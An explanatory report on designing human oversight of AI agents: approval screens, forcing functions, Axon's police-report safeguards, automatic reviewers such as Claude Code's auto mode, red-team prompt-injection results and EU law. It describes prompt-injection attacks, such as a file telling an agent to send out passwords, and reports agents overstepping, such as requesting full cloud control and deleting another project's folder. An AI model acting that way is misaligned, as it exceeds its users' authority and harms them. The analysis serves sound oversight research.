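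Each answer needs a direct quote from its source beside it. The agent's own explanation of why 14 is right would be quicker to read, but it might lead the manager to accept a wrong number.

The second row matters most. A furniture workshop almost certainly stores varnish, and the manager would know this if she noticed the question. On an ordinary form, "None" would look just like the answers the agent found in the firm's records. If it is labelled as an assumption, she can see that she needs to check it against what she knows. The software should apply the label whenever it can't link an answer to a document, because an agent may not recognise its own assumptions.

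The summary of fire precautions needs a link to the whole report because a few paragraphs can leave out something important. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the type of support made little difference to accuracy for short facts. For lists and summaries, people were most accurate with the whole article, although its advantage over the three paragraphs could have been due to chance.

#### A payment

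| Part of the screen | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier's name, as it appears in the firm's records |
| Account number | **One digit differs from the supplier record** |
| Where the number came from | An invoice that arrived by email this morning |
| Amount | $1,200 (order: $1,200; goods received: yes) |
| Can she undo it? | Probably not |

Putting the two account numbers side by side would make them easier to check, but the bank experiment suggests that people could still miss one wrong digit. Software can compare the numbers instantly and without error, so the screen should show the result of that comparison. If there is no earlier record to compare, the screen should show "No earlier record" instead of a green tick.

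Knowing where the account number came from helps the manager decide what to do about the warning. A new number in an emailed invoice may mean that the supplier has changed banks, or that a thief is trying to redirect the payment. She can check by phoning the supplier on a number from the firm's own records, since the phone number on the invoice may be the thief's. When the account numbers match, she can focus on a question the software may not be able to answer, such as whether the firm should pay for hinges that arrived scratched.

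## Does making people do more than click help?

People can click approve without reading, even on a good approval screen. A designer can make this harder by asking the office manager for something she has to think about, such as the amount she expects to pay. Other designs add a test, a second person or a delay.

### Deciding first, or waiting for the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person reason. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from pictures of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI advised them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

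Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, participants had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked for it.

| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with a forcing function | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | n/a |

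Forcing functions reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient about as often with forcing functions (57%) as without them (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. That could be chance, but people who have formed their own answer may well reject some good advice. If so, the method is worth using only where the AI is often wrong or where a mistake does much more harm than a needless correction.

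The three forcing functions did about equally well. Buçinca and colleagues expected the wait to help because people would form their own answer in the meantime. That is plausible for someone answering a dozen questions, but by her five hundredth order the office manager will probably spend the 30 seconds on other mail. At $60 an hour, the wait costs $0.50, as much as comparing the draft with the previous order, so she might as well compare them.

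The paper's abstract reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. On average, participants found the forcing functions more complex, but they were about as willing to use them as the other designs and found the task no harder. The reported trade-off comes from a correlation in which participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This may be as much because some participants were more trusting as because the helpful designs were annoying.

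People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more. When the advice was wrong, the share of their answers that got both the ingredient and its substitute right rose from 2% to 11%. For other people, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove.

#### Two experiments from 2026

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on a task closer to plan approval. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

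The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the "what if" group the most, and only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. According to the abstract, questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but no group accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the control group. An adjusted analysis of accuracy ranks the assumptions group last, but it also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so an employer can't choose between such designs by asking users which one helps.

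In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write a short essay about the four-day work week. Some could use an ordinary chatbot from the start, while others got one that didn't write text for them until they had stated a position and a supporting argument. Without AI help, everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same source material, half of which were flawed.

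People who had to think first caught about 49% of the flawed passages, the same share as people with the ordinary chatbot. They finished judging in 17 minutes instead of 22, but they had spent nearly five minutes longer on the essay, so thinking first moved the work to an earlier stage. They also reported more effort. The passages weren't the participants' own drafts, however, and people may find it easier to notice errors in something they decided themselves, such as an order that lists 4,000 hinges when they wanted 400.

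Neither experiment involved an agent about to spend money or change files, and there seems to be no published test of deciding first in that setting. Deciding first would also give the manager back some of the work she delegated, because she would have to look up the last order to choose a quantity before seeing the draft.

### Filling in what the software leaves out

With a blank field, the manager has to supply only one fact. Suppose the agent has found a quantity of 4,000, but the draft doesn't show it. She types 400 from the stock list, and the software stops the order because the two numbers differ, so she doesn't have to notice the error herself. A wrong quantity gets through only if she and the agent arrive at the same wrong number.

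This works only if the field is blank. If she can see 4,000, she can copy it without thinking, just as she could copy a matching number from the agent's order screen. She also needs a source other than the one the agent used.

Blank fields also cause false alarms. If a user mistypes one quantity in 100 and the agent gets one order in 500 wrong, about five of every six mismatches will be the user's typing errors. The user may soon form a habit of changing their number to match the agent's. Agent studies have not yet measured how many errors blank fields would catch or how quickly this habit would form.

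#### AI-drafted police reports

Some police officers already work with drafts that have gaps. Draft One, from the police technology company Axon, turns an officer's body camera audio into a first-person report, which the officer edits and submits. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes four safeguards, but an officer can satisfy each one without checking the facts.

| Safeguard | A way to satisfy it without checking |
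|---|---|
| The draft has marked gaps where the recording lacked information, and the officer can't submit it while any remain | Delete the markers |
| If the department chooses, the software adds absurd sentences that the officer must remove | Skim for anything absurd |
| If the department chooses, the officer must change 10% to 40% of the words | Move a paragraph, which counts as a change |
| The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report | Type the name |

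The gaps are probably the most useful of these, because the officer may be the only person who knows the missing fact. But the software leaves a gap only where it lacks information. If it mishears a name, the report will contain the wrong name instead of a gap.

The absurd sentences, such as Axon's example about a spy network of trained squirrels, test whether someone has looked at the text. An officer who finds the squirrels has at least skimmed the page, but may still miss an error such as the report saying the wrong man held the knife. The minimum-change rule is an even weaker check, because some of the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues edited a faulty draft but left the error in.

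Many departments don't seem to want the absurd sentences. Axon's chief executive said "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it", as quoted in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The police in Campbell, California, gave their Draft One settings to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, which lists three selected options. Neither the absurd sentences nor the minimum-change rule is among them. Campbell is only one department, and there is no public count of how many use either feature.

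Departments have switched off other safeguards too. By default, Draft One can't write reports on felonies or arrests, but Stanley quotes Axon executives saying that most departments using it at the time used it for all incidents. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes agencies that turned off the tools that show which reports AI wrote.

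There is little evidence on whether the safeguards make officers catch errors. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial of Draft One, measured how quickly officers wrote reports and found no improvement. Officers may have spent any time saved checking the drafts, but the trial wasn't designed to find out. EFF also reports that Axon told one department that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

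Comparing first drafts with final reports may provide better evidence. Axon used to discard the first drafts, but departments can now choose to keep them. EFF reports that a California law passed in 2025 requires departments there to keep them. The comparison would show what officers changed, though someone would still have to check the recordings to find the errors they missed.

Stanley suggests reversing the order of work, so that the officer records a spoken account first and software then transcribes and tidies it. This applies the idea of deciding first to memory, because a machine's version of events can alter what an officer remembers before the officer has written anything down. Draft One can already work from an officer's narration alone, but Axon doesn't store the narration, so nobody can later compare it with the report.

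### Planting errors in daily work

A firm can plant errors to keep reviewers alert as well as to test them. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe its use in measuring how well security officers detect threats. The technique also shows officers more threats than they would otherwise see and gives them feedback they would almost never get from real ones.

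Airports can measure how many planted threats their officers catch, but real bombs are far too rare to measure how many more of them officers catch because of the planted ones. The phone game described earlier gives an optimistic estimate. Its players found 27% of the rarest items and 92% of the more common ones.

Suppose an agent makes 15 errors in 10,000 actions. Planting another 86 would bring the share of faulty actions to 1%. If the manager's detection rate rose as much as the players' did, she would miss about one of the 15 real errors instead of 11. The true benefit would almost certainly be smaller, partly because the rare items in the game may have been harder to recognise. The searchers in the studies by Caruso and colleagues also became more willing to report a target when targets were common, but their ability to recognise one did not reliably change. If the manager responds the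 same way, she will also refuse more correct orders.

Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the method. An officer might learn to spot the artificial look instead of the bomb. In an office, if planted errors are always in the quantity, the manager might learn this and stop reading the address.

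The manager may also resent the tests. She has to deal with 86 extra faults that her employer created, and she may see them as a trap, especially if her score affects her pay. If she starts to assume that every odd order is a test, she may refuse a real forgery without reporting it, and the firm won't learn about it.

The reviewer can also miss a planted error. Even at a 92% detection rate, she would approve about seven of the 86 planted errors. The software therefore has to tag planted actions invisibly and block them even if she approves them. Axon blocks a report until the officer has removed the absurd sentences, but the bug shows that such a block can fail. Changing only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did in its test, is safer. That test measured how often reviewers caught the errors, but no agent study has yet shown that planting errors regularly helps them catch more.

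### A second approver

If one person catches a share *d* of errors, and a second person checks independently and equally well, together they catch

1 − (1 − *d*)²

With the office manager's 30% detection rate, two such people would catch 51%.

Even two people who never speak to each other may catch fewer errors than the formula predicts, because an error that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, nine of 12 programmers fixed the billing defect and one of 12 fixed the class-time defect, an average of 42%. From that average, the formula predicts that two programmers would catch 66% of the defects. Applying it to each defect separately gives 94% for the billing defect and 16% for the class-time defect, an average of 55%.

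Two approvers can also do worse than one. If the manager expects the bookkeeper to check and the bookkeeper assumes the manager already has, each may look less carefully. If one careful manager would catch 30% of errors alone, the two together catch fewer when each one's detection rate falls below about 16%.

Police departments often have a supervisor approve an officer's report. The ACLU describes a study in which 92 senior officers reviewed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The reviewers had an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, but they couldn't tell which ones were AI-assisted. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy but approved them at the same rate. A supervisor who wasn't at the scene can judge whether a report is complete and plausible, but can't tell from the text alone that the software mistranscribed a witness.

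A second approver is therefore most useful with a different source of information. The manager knows whether the hinges arrived, and the bookkeeper can get the account number from the supplier. It also helps if each decides before seeing the other's decision. Adding a second approver roughly doubles the labour and delays the payment until both are free. The second check can also become routine, because a bookkeeper who has never disagreed with the manager has little reason to keep looking. Experiments on agent approval have so far tested people one at a time, so nobody knows how much a second approver would add.

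### A delay or an undo period

An email program can hold a message for a minute after the manager clicks Send, so she can stop it if she remembers that the workshop uses 400 hinges, not 4,000. But nothing during that minute prompts her to think about the order again.

In the experiment by Su and colleagues, another group got the chatbot's writing feature after a set time, regardless of what they had written by then. Of the 60 people who received it, 38 had not yet stated a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. An experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) put the pause after the AI's advice, so users had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision. They could use that time to check the advice, but they could also wait without checking it.

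An undo period can help more if new information arrives before it ends. If the supplier lets customers cancel within an hour and sends an automatic confirmation, the manager sees "4,000" again while she can still cancel. Holding the email back for an hour wouldn't produce that confirmation, because the supplier wouldn't have the order yet. A hold is better for a message containing private data, because she can't take the data back once someone has read it.

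A one-hour hold meant to catch the agent's one wrong order in 500 also delays the other 499, and staff will look for a way around it when an order is urgent. A manager who knows she can undo an order may check it less carefully. Researchers also haven't yet tested whether agents' users make good use of the time they're given to cancel or undo an order.

### One payment, two people and two blank fields

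The furniture maker could combine blank fields with a second approver for payments to a new or changed account. Suppose an emailed invoice for $1,200 of hinges has a new account number. The agent prepares the payment, but neither approver sees the amount or the account number at first.

1. The manager sees the supplier's name and the order. She types the amount she expects to pay, using the purchase order and the delivery note.
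2. The bookkeeper phones the supplier on the number in the firm's records, asks for the account number and types it in.
3. The software compares both entries with the agent's payment. If they match, it shows the complete payment for final approval. If either differs, it stops the payment and shows both people the mismatch.

The manager's entry will expose the error if the agent has misread $1,200 as $12,000, and the bookkeeper's entry will expose a forged invoice. Neither person has to spot a wrong digit, and neither can rely on the other, because they check different things.

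The phone call is the step most likely to become routine. After twenty calls that confirm the number on the invoice, the bookkeeper may start copying the number from the invoice instead of calling, and a forged number would then match. To check whether she still calls, the firm could occasionally put a wrong number in its own copy of an invoice, after blocking the payment. The design also fails if a thief has already changed the phone number in the firm's records.

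If the manager's entry takes one minute and the call takes ten, the check costs about $11 at $60 an hour. For a $1,200 payment, it is worth doing if more than about one in 110 such invoices is forged and the call exposes nearly all the forgeries. For a $12,000 payment, the threshold falls to about one in 1,100. The firm would waste money doing this for every routine payment to an account it has used for years.

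## Is it better to ask less often and let software review the rest?

The furniture maker's two-person check costs about $11 a payment, so the firm needs a cheaper check for most of its agent's actions. For coding agents, the cheaper check is now usually an automatic reviewer, which leaves few decisions to the person.

### How an automatic reviewer works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project before they run. The agent can read files, search text and edit files inside the project without review, since developers can inspect and reverse those edits later.

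That model reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, according to Anthropic. The company removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address. The reviewer wouldn't see the file, but it could detect that the agent was about to send passwords to an address the user hadn't mentioned.

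This partly answers the objection by Wang and colleagues that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a second model in the same way. But it also means the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, also reads shortened tool outputs and can run read-only queries, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

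Claude Code's reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it checks the action again, with reasoning this time, before the final decision. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full process blocked 0.4%.

The standard rules cover irreversible deletion, sending private data outside the firm, switching off security logs, and skipping checks on shared systems. The reviewer also compares the action with the request. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and the reviewer blocked it.

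After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, it asks the person, or stops if nobody is available.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the reviewer as an optional preview for the Team plan. In August it became the default on the main individual and team plans, and from version 2.1.283 it is the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When Anthropic announced the October extension to most Claude apps, it had published safety results only for Claude Code.

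### Would a person add anything?

In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), while the testers refused 143. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
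|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would stop 937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the detection rate by about half a percentage point over the reviewer alone.

If their misses had been independent, the share of commands that got past both would have been

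(910/1,053) × (116/1,053) = 9.5%

Together they would then have stopped about 953 commands, ten more than they did. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the software missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

So few extra catches rarely justify a prompt. At $60 an hour, a ten-second prompt costs about $0.17. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and people catch an extra six of every 1,053 dangerous actions, the prompt pays for itself only if a dangerous action would cost at least about $29,000. If people were more careful and caught 60% of the dangerous actions the software reviewer missed, that threshold would fall to about $2,500.

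#### Asking rarely and giving a reason

The experiment didn't test people who get only a few prompts that explain why each action looks suspicious. They might do much better than the testers, just as people heeded browser malware warnings that were rare and nearly always correct.

How often her prompts would be correct depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose the software flags 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 100 is dangerous, about two thirds of the flags will be correct. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one in six will be correct, and she may learn to dismiss them.

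The closest test so far is in Yan's experiment, where one group decided only on the ten actions that a model had passed to them. They did no better than people who saw all 18 actions. But ten prompts in a few minutes is still frequent, and the prompts described each action without giving the model's reason for passing it on.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how many actions to pass to a reviewer who misses more as prompts accumulate. Suppose she catches 17% of the dangerous actions she sees when she gets few prompts and 5% when she gets many, which were the early and late rates for Anthropic's testers. With few prompts that included 60% of the dangerous actions, she would stop about 10% of the total, twice as many as if she got many prompts and saw every dangerous action.

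Asking people can still be worse than blocking. If the software had asked the testers about the 937 commands it blocked, and they had answered as they did in the experiment, 800 of them would have run.

#### What the reviewer misses

The 89% comes from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

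In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

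Software does even worse when it has to judge whether the agent understood the request. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten AI models reviewed code that was either correct or built on a wrong assumption about what the user wanted. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that a reviewer can't supply information missing from the request, even if it is good at recognising dangerous commands.

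### Results outside the experiment

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

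These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If there were ten harmful sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite the equal number of harmful sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

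#### Attacks on the reviewer

Anthropic had two outside firms attack the system. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of these to improve the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

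Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. But we learn little about new scenarios from repeating the same one, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%.

The result also provides little evidence of how much the reviewer contributed, because even without one, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could practise on the current system might do better.

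With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 19% of the attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% succeeded with one. This is better evidence that a reviewer can help. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, and the test did not include the safeguards in either company's own browser tools.

#### Harm that the command doesn't show

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He gives the example of a software package that tells the agent to fetch model files before running its tests, using a program that also steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

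In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested commands with a similar problem. The same cleanup and rebuild command may delete only temporary files in one project but all the source code in another, depending on a file the command uses. Their reviewer, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then judges the result. If it blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state.

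In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command would damage files, Caper let the harm through in 7.8%, while each of six existing systems did so in at least 35%. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the command was safe. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it was tested with another company's model as the reviewer, so its rate with its own model could differ. Wu and colleagues wrote these tasks themselves, but Caper also did best on an independent set, where it let harm through in 6.7% of tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems.

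Caper cuts off the network during the trial run and reports any attempt to connect, because restoring the earlier state can't recall an email or a payment. Someone still has to decide whether to send the email.

#### Who decided?

Michael and Roesner object to software reviewers that users can't see or control, such as the one that let Claude create an email draft under the "Needs approval" setting. They found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they can barely adjust. Codex at least had a visible setting, but it covered every tool in a session, so a user couldn't let the software review file edits while she reviewed email actions herself.

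The office manager may want to read every email to customers, however good the reviewer is, so a higher detection rate doesn't resolve this objection. She can arrange this only if the agent tells her which decisions are hers and doesn't quietly change them.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on) themselves, and has called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully. Auto mode may not stop at the right moment, so someone who follows this advice needs an explicit rule that makes the agent ask first.

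### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single actions, but a plan can look right and still fail.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an old model, for six simulated tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three had faults. Some participants could edit the plans, and some could approve or correct each step as the assistant carried it out.

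Most people who couldn't edit the plans trusted whatever plan they saw. Between 81% and 97% trusted each of the sound plans, and only 3% to 21% distrusted each of the faulty ones. Some of the faults were easy to miss. In one task, the plan put two currency trades in a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left out a trade. A reader could see both trades in the plan and reasonably think it complete.

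Editing raised that plan's average quality only from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, and all three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Letting people change a plan therefore doesn't guarantee a better one, at least when most of them can't tell which plans need changing.

A travel task shows why plan approval can't replace later checks. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 6% of cases when it carried out the unedited plan on its own and in 23% when people could approve or correct each step.

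Better models will make fewer such errors, but details that a plan leaves out, such as an account number, will still need their own check.

### Writing the rules in advance

With standing rules, a user decides once how the agent should treat a whole category of actions. Yan gave a third group of 35 participants four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each one before supervising the same simulated day as the other groups.

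People in the rules group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action and 54% for people helped by the model. Only the difference from people who approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned everyone who joined late in recruitment to the rules group, but excluding them gave a similar result.

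Participants postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. When prompted, people in this group approved 67% of unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

It is unclear why they approved so many. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. The comparison is also inexact because they saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask".

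Choosing "ask" can be sensible when a category includes both wanted and unwanted actions. A rule against all spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information. No task required it, though participants couldn't have known that in advance.

The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. Narrower rules might work better. For example, the office manager could allow hinge orders of up to $1,500 from her usual supplier and forbid payments to accounts outside her records. Software can enforce both rules without interpreting her wishes.

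### Reusing an earlier approval within limits

A user can also build up narrow rules as she works. If she clicks "Always allow" when an agent wants to email a brochure to a customer, many systems will then let the agent email any file to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, which is designed to offer narrower choices, such as letting the agent send that customer files from the sales folder.

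ConLeash describes each action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does. An earlier approval covers a new action only if the new action is no broader in any of these four respects. If the user approved a search of the sales folder and the agent later tries to search the user's whole home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash alongside an ordinary "Always allow" button, and fifteen preferred ConLeash. They chose a lasting permission in 46% of decisions with ConLeash and 13% with the ordinary button. ConLeash let 42% of actions through based on earlier approvals. Participants also wrote 48 rules in plain language, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

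Li and colleagues found that people will use narrow permissions, but they didn't measure whether participants caught more harmful actions at the remaining prompts. The study therefore doesn't show whether people read those prompts more carefully.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 actions. They counted 291 that went beyond what the user had already approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of these (96%), while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six (2%).

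Auto mode checks for danger, and going beyond an earlier approval is often harmless, so this result doesn't mean that it missed 98% of harmful actions. ConLeash also had an advantage because its designers defined what counted as a crossing. But some crossings would matter to a user. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary local file operation.

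### Choosing when to ask

An agent can also stop at a few chosen points in a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to place these stops to save the user time. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the rest, the chance that *k* steps are all correct is *p*ᵏ. Each step in their eight-step shopping task succeeded 87.5% of the time, so the chance of finishing without an error was only 34%.

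Each check takes time, but the longer the agent runs unchecked, the more work the user may have to search through and the agent may have to repeat. In the shopping task, repeating a step took 20 seconds. If the first of eight steps goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat all eight, which takes 160 seconds. A check after step four cuts that to 80 seconds. The researchers' method works backwards from the final step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

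Forty-eight people tried both approaches in three kinds of simulated task. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the chosen checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, which took about 29% less time, while late errors took 4.5% more. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

Only one of each participant's seven tasks was free of errors, so people had good reason to check. With a better agent, checking would help less. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, an eight-step task would have a 92% chance of being error-free, and a check halfway would usually only add time.

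The model also assumes that people notice errors when they check, and the only harm it counts is lost time. It might therefore leave out the check before a payment if the agent is nearly always right. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest studying checkpoints that are compulsory for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### Which actions need a person?

The results suggest sorting actions by whether someone can undo them before they do harm, how much harm they could do, and whether the right answer depends on something only the user knows. The first two determine how much checking an action warrants, and the third determines whether a person should do the checking.

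Some products already do part of this. Claude Code, for example, lets its agent edit project files without review. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. But reversibility and cost aren't enough to decide when to ask the user, because software can often check a large payment better than a person can, while only the user can decide how to answer an angry customer.

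Nobody has tested the following division for the furniture maker's office, but it shows how the questions work together.

| Action | Can she undo it? | Possible loss | Who can judge it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices into folders | Yes | Small | Software | Go ahead and keep a log |
| Reorder 400 hinges from the usual supplier | For an hour | Moderate | Software, from past orders | Go ahead within set limits, otherwise ask |
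| Book a refundable hotel room for a trade fair | Until the deadline | Small | Mostly the manager | Book it, then show her the details and the deadline |
| Permanently delete old customer records | No | Large | The manager, with the firm's retention rules | Move them to an archive first and ask before deleting |
| Reply to a customer who wants a refund | No | Moderate | The manager | Prepare a draft and wait for her decision |
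| Pay an invoice to a new account | Probably not | Large | The supplier, by phone | Stop until two people have entered the details |

The manager would approve three of the six as part of her normal work: the deletion, the reply and the payment. A single click isn't enough for the payment, because she doesn't know the right account number. She is the best judge of the reply, and a second AI reviewer can't tell her whether she wants to keep the customer.

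Changing the action is sometimes better than checking it. Archiving the records instead of deleting them makes a mistaken approval reversible, so it does less harm. The hotel booking can also be undone, but only if the manager sees the details before the cancellation deadline.

Software, not the agent, should work out which row an action belongs in, using the pending action and the firm's records. It also has to add up related actions. If orders under $1,500 go ahead without a prompt, ten orders of $1,400 would cost the firm $14,000 before anyone saw them. The limit should therefore also apply to the day's total.

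## Does the law treat a final click as human oversight, and who answers for it?

The furniture maker is generally free to let its agent order hinges without asking anyone, because legal rules on human involvement mostly concern decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a benefit.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes many such uses as high-risk. Under its Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

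A Refuse button lets the overseer override the system, but it doesn't help her understand the output. Parasuraman and Manzey found that even training doesn't prevent automation bias, so the requirement on it is weak. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. A company could show that its staff had taken a course on automation bias, but testing whether they catch planted errors would provide much better evidence.

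The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But this requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match could do the most harm in these areas.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but a few days before that date an amending law postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

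### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception is when a person has explicitly consented, but they can still demand that a human step in.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a final click. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and an employee confirms the rejection, the bank can argue that a person made the decision.

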